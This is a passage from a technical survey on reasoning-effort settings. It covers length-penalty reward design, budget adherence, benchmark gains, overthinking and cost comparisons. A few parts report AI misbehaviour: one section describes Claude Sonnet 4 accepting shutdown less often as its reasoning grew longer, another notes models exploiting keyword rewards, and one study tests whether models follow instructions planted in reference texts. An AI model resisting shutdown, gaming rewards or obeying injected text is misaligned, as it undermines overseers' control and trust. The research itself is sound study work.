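$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathrm{clip}\bigl(\alpha\,(n - |y|) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\bigr)$$

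The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.68 at 400 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.38 at 1,400. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length. Shorter correct answers now earn more, and a correct answer that runs slightly over the requested length still earns more than a wrong one. L1-Max often did better than L1-Exact while using as little as half the tokens.

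Both versions beat budget forcing by 20 to 25 percentage points at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens. The trained models adapt their reasoning to the budget. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones, which suggests that much of what the model cuts at shorter budgets is checking.

The experiments used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, but at least one company, Naver of Korea, has applied the method to a commercial model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver used five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and trained with the exact rule for about 300 steps, then with the maximum rule for about 100.

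*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) proposes a coarser version, with prompts for short, moderate and long reasoning modes. A short-mode response receives a fixed penalty if it exceeds a quarter of the maximum length, and a moderate-mode response receives one if it exceeds half. Long mode has no such threshold. This is closer than L1 to the effort levels in commercial products, because the user asks for a kind of response rather than a number of tokens.

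### Rewarding the shorter of several attempts

Choosing a target requires some idea of how long a problem should take. The group-relative penalty avoids this by comparing attempts at the same question. It comes from *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give the formula in this form:

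$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}, \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \beta \times \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if correct} \\ \min(0, s_i) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

The weight β sets how much length counts. Suppose three attempts have lengths of 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens:

| Length | Length score if correct | Length score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
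| 400 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,600 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model shouldn't learn to guess quickly. The rule also adapts to difficulty, because a 10,000-token solution to a hard problem gets the full bonus if it is the shortest in its group.

However, the rule keeps rewarding shorter responses no matter how short they already are. Correct attempts of 400, 410 and 420 tokens get the same length scores as those in the table, so a difference of 20 tokens counts as much as a difference of 1,200.

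Making β smaller doesn't fully solve this with GRPO. When every attempt is correct, the rewards differ only because of length. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels β. If three attempts have evenly spaced lengths, the shortest and longest get advantages of about +1.2 and −1.2, whether β is 1 or 0.01.

A similar problem arises when every attempt is wrong. Wrong attempts of 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens receive rewards of 0, 0 and −0.5β. As Lewis-Lim and colleagues note, the rule itself never rewards incorrect responses for brevity, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. The two shorter attempts are above that average, so training makes them more likely. The model would then learn to stop sooner on problems it can't yet solve, and these may be the problems that longer attempts would eventually have solved.

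Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open-weight models under all three rules to see whether shorter traces became less faithful, which they usually did. They trained the models on maths problems but measured the traces on prediction and decision tasks, such as diagnosing diabetes from patient records. On Qwen3-8B, the group-relative rule shortened traces by 65%, against 42% for ThinkPrune. Length training on one subject can therefore change how much a model reasons about another. The difference between the two rules is consistent with ThinkPrune's design, which gives no incentive to shorten a response that is already within its limit.

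### When the penalty hurts accuracy

The crudest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward for every response. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that if the amount is large, the model can collapse into overly short, wrong answers, while a small amount may shorten responses slowly or not at all. The collapse happens because, early in training, a model can always shorten its response but can't always find the right answer, so it can gain reward more easily by being brief. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes the same failure in GRPO with length penalties, where accuracy falls abruptly as responses shrink, often early in a run.

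One remedy is to charge only correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a rule by Arora and Zanette that does this:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the lengths of correct responses to the same question, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.75, and one a standard deviation longer gets about 0.63. If α is at most 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Wrong answers all get 0, so the model doesn't learn to give up early.

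The rule also uses a training algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward, without dividing by the spread of rewards. A small α therefore has a small effect even when every attempt is correct. But the rule still compares lengths within each question, so it tends to keep pushing for shorter attempts, as the group-relative rule does.

Another remedy is to apply the length penalty only to the questions that the model already answers correctly most often, as in GRPO-λ, which the survey describes. *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues) argues that any fixed penalty is hard to tune because the model's abilities change during training. It treats length as a constraint and adjusts the strength of the penalty as training proceeds.

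*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models exploited rewards designed to encourage longer responses and more complex reasoning. In one variant, the reward counted keywords associated with reasoning, and the experimenters capped the count at 20 so that the model wouldn't just learn to produce the keywords. Such exploitation is probably why published recipes for high effort mostly relax a penalty on length instead of rewarding length. At effort 100, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still receives a penalty for each token, but a much smaller one than at lower effort settings.

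### Learning from examples and running counts

A developer can also teach length control by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on questions, each paired with a budget label and a worked solution of about that length. The model learns to produce similar text when given the same label. CtrlCoT uses this approach, shortening existing traces to different degrees and training the model on the results.

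Imitation avoids the reward problems above because there is no length reward to exploit. The quality of the control depends on the examples. If the short solutions leave out an important step, the model learns to leave it out too. Imitation also doesn't test whether the model can get the right answer in the space allowed, which may be why some developers follow it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4's distillation falls between imitation and reinforcement learning, because the student learns from a teacher's probabilities but on text the student wrote.

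Models also have trouble following a token budget stated at the start of a prompt, because they don't count their own output reliably and the number is thousands of tokens back by the time it matters. BudgetThinker inserts special tokens into the trace at intervals to mark how much of the budget remains. Its training combines supervised examples containing these tokens with reinforcement learning that takes length into account. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B writes similar reminders itself, noting how many tokens it has used and how many are left. The reminders use a little of the budget, but they let the model start wrapping up before it reaches the limit.

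### How closely models keep to a budget

The table compares the controls that have been measured. The measurements come from different tasks, so the table is a guide to what each control does, not a ranking.

| Model | Request or limit | Measured length |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact, maths | Targets of 512 to 3,600 tokens | Average about 3% off target |
| L1-Exact, other reasoning tasks | Same targets | Average about 21% off |
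| L1-Exact, general knowledge | Same targets | Average about 41% off |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after ThinkPrune | 2,000-token limit in final training stage | Averages of 1,938 on MATH-500 and 5,631 on AIME |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Effort 25 raised to 100 | 2.0 to 3.1 times longer |
| Claude Opus 5, robotics | Budgets of 4,000 and 32,000 | Medians of 387 and 420 per turn |

The 3% figure for L1 understates how far individual responses miss their target length. Aggarwal and Welleck calculated it from the average length of all responses, so a response that is 20% too long cancels one that is 20% too short. Their root-mean-square error, in which errors don't cancel, was 18% on maths. Longer training reduced it to 10% and halved the average error on other reasoning tasks. The largest errors came mainly from high budgets on tasks such as MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where long reasoning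 is mostly unnecessary and missing the target may be more sensible than meeting it.

The Claude result comes from *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026). An eightfold increase in the budget raised the median amount of thinking by less than a tenth. The study concludes that the budget is only a cap, which a single request rarely approaches, and it treats the two settings as repeated samples of one model instead of different levels of effort. Another possibility is that the budget setting never reached the model, since Anthropic's recent models reject token budgets. Either way, labelling the two runs "low" and "high" reasoning would be misleading, because the amount of thinking was nearly the same in both.

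For most commercial models, it is hard to tell which of these training methods was used. OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those it used for o3, but doesn't report how it rewarded length at each effort level. The developer guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explain how to choose a setting and roughly what to expect, but don't describe the reward used in training. Outsiders therefore don't know how heavily training penalises length at low effort, or whether the penalty also applies to wrong answers. They can still look for signs in the output, for example by checking whether a model at low effort writes unusually short traces on the problems it fails.

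## How performance changes as the setting is raised

Raising a reasoning model's effort setting usually raises its score. The gain can be large or close to zero, depending on the model and the task, and on some tasks longer reasoning seems to lower accuracy. These declines are harder to interpret than the gains, because models also write more on hard questions.

### Gains on long data tasks

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, nearly all of them at several effort levels, on 210 data-analysis tasks about a simulated food delivery company in New York City with 81 million orders a year. Each model works as an agent that searches a database of 235 tables, analyses the data in Python and then takes an action, such as banning accounts, filing a forecast or cutting a bonus budget. The simulator records which accounts are fraudulent, so the grading software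 can score a list of bans by the money it saves, minus the cost of banning honest customers. Perfect performance on a task scores 100.

The table gives average scores for nine of the models. A dash marks a level that the model doesn't offer.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
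| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Every GPT-6 and Claude model with an effort setting scored higher with each increase in effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score more than doubled between low and extra-high.

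A higher effort level can let a model solve a task it otherwise fails. In one task, the model has to fill in a marketing dashboard that compares how well discount offers worked on members and non-members of a company's subscription scheme. The hard part is working out who was a member when each message went out, because if a member's card payment fails, the benefits continue for seven days and then stop, but the contract stays on the books for about two more weeks. Only three of the 47 combinations of model and effort level produced the right table: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at extra-high. The same three models failed at every lower level.

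Finding an error doesn't guarantee that a model will fix it. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates, as many of the failing runs did. It then compared its list of members with one day's 198,230 orders and found 1,057 in which a supposed member had received no benefit. It rebuilt the list from billing records, which overcorrected, then found the seven-day rule and rebuilt the list again, leaving seven mismatches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran a similar check at high effort and found 1,363 mismatches. It then tried two new rules, one contradicted by 976 orders and the other by 1,247, and chose the one that more orders contradicted.

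Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored lower at high effort than at medium, by 0.7 and 1.9 points. Tomitsuka and colleagues don't attribute these drops to effort, which seems right because the confidence intervals are about 2 to 8 points on either side and each model attempted each task only once per level. A second run could easily reverse the order.

Qwen 3.8 Max may also lose points at high effort because longer traces fill its context window sooner, even if its reasoning is no worse. It was the only model to fill its window before finishing, which happened in 65 of its runs, about a tenth of the total.

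### Why the gains shrink

Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points from the first increase in effort, 5.9 from the second and only 4.0 from the third. One likely reason for the diminishing returns is that a benchmark mixes questions that need very different amounts of reasoning. Suppose that 10 questions need up to 1,000 tokens each, 10 more need between 1,000 and 2,000, 10 more between 2,000 and 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the trace length then solves 10 more questions but adds twice as many tokens as the previous doubling. This produces the logarithmic curve that Anthropic reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

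Not every model follows this pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 5.9, 14.9 and 11.5 points over the same three steps, and GPT-6 Astra gained 11.8, 2.5 and 4.2. Part of the difference may come from how developers space their levels. For example, the step from "high" to "max" on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adds far more tokens than the step below it. A curve plotted against level names therefore can't show how much each additional token raises the score.

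Gains also shrink because some failures don't come from too little reasoning. In one group of Argo-Bench tasks, the model has to decide where to cut $9.6 million from the company's courier bonuses. The company pays these bonuses to avoid surge pay, the higher rates it otherwise has to offer at busy times. Some versions of the prompt don't mention this purpose.

On one of those versions, GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort found the zones and hours where the company had randomly withheld bonuses, estimated how couriers had responded, and cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work. Its statistics were careful, but it pursued the wrong goal. The plan scored 0 because it would have lost $86,281, whereas an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the purpose of the bonuses from the same prompt and scored 99.

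Prompts that explained the purpose and mentioned the random withholding raised the average score on these tasks, across all models and effort levels, from 18.5 to 61.7. No model gained that much on the whole benchmark by going from low to extra-high effort. A developer whose agent keeps failing may do better to try a clearer prompt before a higher setting.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) argues that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate them, and that longer reasoning is not itself the source of improvement. The dashboard task fits this well, because the models could check their lists against the order records. In the bonus task, they had no similar way to check whether the goal was right.

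### Harder questions gain more

An average score may not show where the gain comes from. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used 160 short puzzles to study abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation from incomplete evidence. In each puzzle, the reader picks the better of two explanations for two observations. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The options are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or, correctly, that Alec's phone started ringing during a performance.

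The study analysed responses from 120 people, each of whom answered 40 of the puzzles, and used their accuracy to sort the puzzles by difficulty. It also ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on all 160 at low and high effort. The published percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers:

| Puzzles | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest third (52) | 28 (53.8%) | 36 (69.2%) |
| The rest (108) | 104 (96.3%) | 102 (94.4%) |
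| All (160) | 132 (82.5%) | 138 (86.3%) |

On the hardest puzzles, where guessing would get half right, the model did barely better than guessing at low effort and solved eight more at high effort. On the rest, it had almost no room to improve and got two fewer right at high effort. The overall gain of less than 4 points combines these two results.

The gain of eight puzzles is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it comes from one small model on one kind of question. The study's measure of difficulty is a strength because it is based on people's answers and so doesn't depend on how long the model's traces were or which puzzles the model got wrong.

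The benefit of effort grows with difficulty only up to a point. One Argo-Bench task asks how many location reports the couriers' app sent each month. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier is idle, but the database keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 46 got every monthly count wrong, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 at extra-high added the missing reports. Effort probably helps most on questions just beyond what a model can do at a low setting. The setting will look almost useless on a benchmark where a model already scores 95% or scores close to zero.

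### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers use "overthinking" for two problems. A model may spend thousands of tokens on an easy question without changing its answer, which only wastes money and time, or the extra reasoning may turn a right answer into a wrong one. When performance falls as reasoning gets longer, researchers call it inverse scaling.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce such a fall. They tested nine models that are now several generations old, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

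The simplest task is a counting question. The prompt mentions two things, such as an apple and an orange, then gives one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The distractors are either irrelevant mathematical statements or snippets of Python code, and the answer is always 2. A second task asks the model to predict a student's grade from details such as hours of study, sleep and stress. The third consists of logic puzzles in which the model combines clues to fill in a grid.

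The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways:

- In the controlled design, the prompt asked for a particular amount of reasoning, with phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and a token budget. For OpenAI's models, the researchers used the low, medium and high settings instead.
- In the natural design, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The model answered each question five times, and the researchers sorted the answers by the length of their traces. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest answers to all the questions with that of the second-shortest, and so on.

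| Task | Controlled design | Natural design |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90%; o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell by a similar amount; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, code distractors | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; o3 improved | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 was stable |
| Predicting grades, no examples | Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini got worse; Qwen3-32B improved | Mostly flat or noisy |
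| Predicting grades, with examples | Mostly flat | Mostly flat |
| Logic puzzles | Mixed; Opus 4 improved, fell and then recovered | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all fell |

The traces suggest how some of the errors arise. On the counting questions, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. On the grades task, Opus 4's predictions without reasoning depended mainly on hours of study, which is the best predictor of grades (a correlation of 0.73). As its traces got longer, its predictions depended more on sleep and stress, which are plausible but weaker predictors. Showing the model other students' details and grades largely corrected this.

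Models made a different kind of error when a question resembled a well-known puzzle. One question starts like the birthday paradox, a probability puzzle about people in a room who share a birthday, but only asks how many rooms there are. Models tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution. In the controlled design, o3 did better on such questions when they contained more distractors, probably because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

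Models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. One of these, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant information, so distractors alone aren't enough to cause a decline. The models' accuracy also declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a collection on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues wrote new tasks because existing benchmarks didn't show the effect. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can go with lower accuracy, but not that this is common in ordinary use.

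### Answers about being turned off

The same study tested the models on 15 sets of questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety. In one set, Survival Instinct, the model is typically told that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug it, then asked whether it is okay with that. As reasoning increased, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

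Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to write that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it acknowledged some preference for continuing. With 16,384 tokens, its language was less practical and more emotional, and it often described reluctance to lose the ability to interact with people and help them. Many of these longer responses also raised the possibility that the preference was only simulated.

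This is fairly weak evidence about self-preservation. Gema and colleagues chose to focus on Survival Instinct because its trends were clear, while most results on the other sets were flat or noisy. With this many sets and models, a few clear trends could appear by chance. The questions also measure which option a model picks, which may have little to do with what it would do if someone tried to turn it off. The result still matters for testing because a test at one budget would have missed the 13-point change.

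### Whether 2026 models show the same decline

No one seems to have published a rerun of these tasks on the frontier models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies that use other tasks, and it is mixed.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) applies the natural design to other benchmarks, again with five answers per question sorted by length. Without distractors (misleading material added to the prompt), longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model in the comparison. The distractors also made the traces longer.

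*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether a model can ignore instructions that appear inside a reference text. Turning thinking on made Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this. Larger models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, could benefit from thinking. The researchers switched thinking on and off themselves, so differences in the questions can't explain the result.

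*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write instructions for a team of subagents, giving each one only the information it needed. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 16 at low effort, 19 at medium and 16 at high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 0, 5 and 2. The paper calls medium effort the sweet spot, but for both models medium beat high by only three scenarios, which is too small a difference to rule out chance. The paper also measured how often models passed on a useless piece of advice planted in the prompt. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 23.3% at low effort to 40.0% at high, in the same direction as the 2025 results on distractors.

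On Argo-Bench, by contrast, the newer Claude models improved with every increase in effort, even though most of the benchmark's 235 tables are irrelevant to any given task (one reference solution reads only six). The comparison isn't exact, because an agent chooses which tables to open, whereas the counting questions include the distractors in the prompt. Still, the 2025 results on Claude models are a poor basis for predicting that Claude Opus 5.5 will do worse at high effort. The evidence that the problem persists is stronger for small models and for prompts that contain misleading text.

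### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

Many claims about overthinking start from the observation that wrong answers have longer traces than right ones. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on medical benchmarks for reasoning models of different sizes and from different developers. It also compares low, medium and high effort for two of them, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Higher effort improved scores on almost all of the datasets, even though both models used more tokens on the questions they got wrong.

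These findings are compatible because hard questions cause both long traces and wrong answers. Take an imaginary test with 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 500 tokens each, 95 right | 1,000 tokens each, 96 right |
| Hard questions | 2,000 tokens each, 40 right | 6,000 tokens each, 60 right |
| Total right | 135 of 200 | 156 of 200 |
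| Average trace, right answers | 944 tokens | 2,923 tokens |
| Average trace, wrong answers | 1,885 tokens | 5,545 tokens |

At both settings, the wrong answers have traces about twice as long as the right ones. Thinking less would still give the model 21 fewer correct answers, so the last two rows alone are not a reason to reduce its thinking. Warner and colleagues likewise reject the conclusion that more thinking leads to more wrong answers in their own data.

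Arthur's study supports the assumption behind this example. Every model produced longer traces on puzzles that took people longer, after adjusting for puzzle length. For gpt-oss-20b, this held at both low and high effort. People and models also tended to fail on the same puzzles. People were right 48.7% of the time on puzzles that at least 75% of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least 75% of the models got right.

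Output limits can add to the pattern. In the Medmarks tests, MiroThinker 1.5 30B reached the cap of about 32,000 tokens in 13% of its evaluations. A response that stops at the cap has the maximum possible length, and it may well have no final answer to mark as correct.

Sorting several answers to the same question by length, as in the natural design, removes differences between questions but not between attempts. A model may find a good approach at once on one attempt, but start badly on another and keep writing while it tries to recover. The second attempt is longer and more likely to be wrong, but stopping it early wouldn't have made it right.

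The most dramatic result in the 2025 study, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, appeared only in the natural design, so attempts that went badly from the start could account for much of it. The same caution applies to the results in *Lost in the Noise*. Claude Opus 4's smaller fall is better evidence that longer reasoning hurt performance, because it also appeared when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

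### Designs that separate length from difficulty

The table lists five ways to study the effect of longer reasoning.

| Design | What stays the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the traces of right and wrong answers | The model and setting | Hard questions draw longer traces |
| Sort several answers to each question by length | The question | Attempts that go badly run longer |
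| Pair long and short answers that follow the same plan | The question and the plan | Attempts that changed plan drop out |
| Make the model continue a trace | The question and the reasoning so far | The model would normally have stopped |
| Run every question at every setting | The questions | The setting may change more than length |

Wang and Reid (2026) used the third design in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled 25 models many times on the same questions and looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan, where one was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Software removed the numbers from both traces, and another language model then judged whether the plans matched.

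In the unmatched samples, longer traces were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for the small model Qwen3-4B. In the matched pairs, the difference almost disappeared. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answer was right about half a percentage point less often on MATH-500. A group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were about 2 points more accurate with the longer answer. Both results held when the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge of whether the plans matched.

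Wang and Reid also examined what the additional text was for. Checking distinguished the pairs in which the longer answer won from those in which it lost, most clearly for the DeepSeek models, but restating and elaborating did not. In a separate experiment, padding short traces with fluent text that contained no reasoning did not reproduce the benefit of real explanation. A model that fills its budget with restatement would therefore gain little from a larger budget.

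However, matching the plans may also remove some of the harm the study is meant to measure. If a model reaches the right answer, doubts it and switches to a longer approach that fails, its trace follows a different plan from a short, correct trace, so the pair may be left out of the comparison. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this kind of failure. The matched pairs are therefore good evidence that wordiness does little harm, but much weaker evidence that second-guessing is harmless.

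Forcing a model to continue can catch this failure. Adding "Wait" through budget forcing keeps the question and the earlier reasoning the same, so if the answer changes from right to wrong, the difficulty of the question can't be the explanation. *Thinking Long, but Short* reviews work on lengthening traces and reports that accuracy first rises with length, then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. Wang and Reid cite *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) for a similar rise and fall. The weakness of this design is that it pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped. A model trained to follow effort levels might use the extra tokens quite differently.

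The last design in the table, which Argo-Bench and Arthur both used, is the most useful for choosing a setting. Each question appears at every level, so its difficulty can't favour one level over another. This design measures the effect of the whole setting, not of length alone, since higher effort on Claude models, for instance, also changes how many tool calls they make. The combined effect is the one that matters in practice, because a developer who raises the setting gets all of these changes together. Measuring it well takes several runs at each level, especially near the top of the scale, where gains of a point or two are hard to tell from noise.

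## How to compare models that each have several settings

To compare two reasoning models that each have several effort levels, a tester has to decide what to hold equal. The four common choices can produce different rankings of the same models.

| What the tester holds equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| The label, such as "high" | What does a user get by choosing the same word in both products? |
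| The number of tokens | Which model gets more out of a given length of text? |
| Money or time | Which model suits a fixed budget or deadline? |
| Nothing: each model runs at its best setting | What can each model do if cost doesn't matter? |

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing 47 complete browser games from specifications. A game counts as a success only if it passes every required check, including tests that run it in a browser and send it real player input. Every model ran at its maximum effort setting. The table shows six of the models, and its last two columns include the cost of failed games.

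| Model | Successes | Output tokens per game | Cost per game | Output tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 55,500 | $4.44 | 100,000 | $8.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 142,400 | $11.85 | 279,000 | $23.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21 | 45,700 | $1.79 | 102,000 | $4.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 203,600 | $0.25 | 532,000 | $0.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 72,300 | $2.55 | 227,000 | $8.00 |
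| Hunyuan 3 | 10 | 88,900 | $0.18 | 418,000 | $0.84 |

GPT-6 Astra had the most successes and used the fewest output tokens per success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used five times as many tokens per success but cost about a twelfth as much. A tester who gave each model the same number of tokens would therefore prefer Astra, while a buyer with little money would prefer DeepSeek.

### The same label

In the table above, "maximum effort" meant 45,700 output tokens per game for GPT-5.6 Sol and 203,600 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Software can translate a label differently for each model, and developers train their models to follow it in different ways, so "high" on one model need not match "high" on another. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that Kimi K3's training penalized runs that exceeded a token budget set for each problem, while Inkling learned to follow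 a continuous effort value with a penalty for each token.

The cost of running a model can vary even at the same documented effort level. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) sent the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME to Claude Sonnet 5, five times with effort set to high and five times with the effort field left out. Anthropic documents the default as high, so the two settings should have been equivalent. Calls with effort set to high cost 8.0 cents each, and calls without the field cost 7.0 cents, a difference of 1.0 cent (95% interval 0.2 to 2.0). Accuracy was 92.7% and 91.3% respectively, a difference too small to show which setting was more accurate.

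Leaving the field out may differ slightly from choosing high. The difference in cost could also come from a few very long traces, since the most expensive calls cost more than ten times the median. Either way, a 15% cost gap between two models at the same label would be weak evidence that one reasons more.

### Equal numbers of tokens

Each developer builds its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the same text can have different token counts on different models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The number of characters per token differed by about 20–50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for numbers and emojis. The difference for numbers matters when comparing models on maths, because the traces contain many numbers.

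A new version of a model can also change how much text a token covers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as on Opus 4.6. The programmer Simon Willison measured a ratio of 1.46 on one long prompt, which came to 7,335 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 5,039 on Opus 4.6. According to *M-GATE* (2026), Claude 4.7 and 4.8 average 3.1 characters per token in English, against about 4.2 to 4.8 for other tokenizers. A budget of 10,000 tokens would therefore hold about 31,000 characters of English on those Claude models and 42,000 to 48,000 on others.

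A tester can correct for this by counting characters, but only if the full trace is visible. When the provider hides it, the billed token count is the only measure of its length.

The cost of a token depends on the size of the model and how busy the hardware is. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) calculates that, for one model on one chip, the relative cost of an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of requests sharing the chip rises from 1 to 70.

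The tester also has to decide which tokens to count. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), where models had to reply with emojis, Grok 4 Fast used 124 billed tokens per emoji in Bangla, while seven other systems used 1.4 to 4.4. Nearly all of Grok's tokens were reasoning, so the comparison mostly measured whether reasoning was on.

On single-question benchmarks, reasoning usually makes up most of the output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts its median share of generated-token cost at 94.7%. Agents, however, reprocess their growing history at every step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash processed 13 million input tokens per game in GameASG-Bench, about 64 times its output. Matching two agents on reasoning tokens can therefore leave most of their cost uncontrolled.

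Using equal token counts works best for comparing methods on one model, because the tokenizer and the computation per token stay the same. Budget guidance and budget forcing were compared this way.

### Equal money or time

Measuring cost in money puts input, reasoning and answers into one unit. The comparison has to use the money actually spent, because a model with cheap tokens can use so many of them that it costs more. Moon cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which ranking models by listed price gave the wrong order of actual cost in about a third of 336 comparisons.

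Prices also change, and they include the provider's margin or discount. A comparison in dollars can help a buyer choose a model on a particular date, but it doesn't measure the model's efficiency.

Time can matter more than the bill. Sun and colleagues estimate a full cost by adding the value of a user's waiting time:

$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N_{\text{out}}}{3600\,r}$$

Here C_API is the provider's bill, N_out is the number of generated tokens, r is the model's speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, set to $33.54, the average across all US occupations. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort cost $1.24 per task in charges and $4.62 with waiting included, which implies a wait of about six minutes. The second figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is closer to an upper estimate for people who leave agents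 running in the background. The formula also leaves out the time that tools take to run, so the actual cost could be higher.

### Drawing and reading a cost-accuracy curve

A cost-accuracy curve shows each model at all its settings, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. The tester runs every task at every setting and plots one point per setting, with the average cost per task on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. The average has to include failed and unfinished runs, because the user pays for those too. A line then joins each model's points in order of effort. ARC Prize, the organization behind a series of reasoning benchmarks, draws these lines on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

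The chart can answer several questions:

- At a given cost, the higher line belongs to the model that scores better for that money.
- At a given score, the line further to the left belongs to the cheaper model.
- If two lines cross, neither model is better at every budget.
- If a point has another point above it and to its left, nobody should choose it on these measures, because the other option costs less and scores more. The points that remain form what economists call a Pareto frontier.

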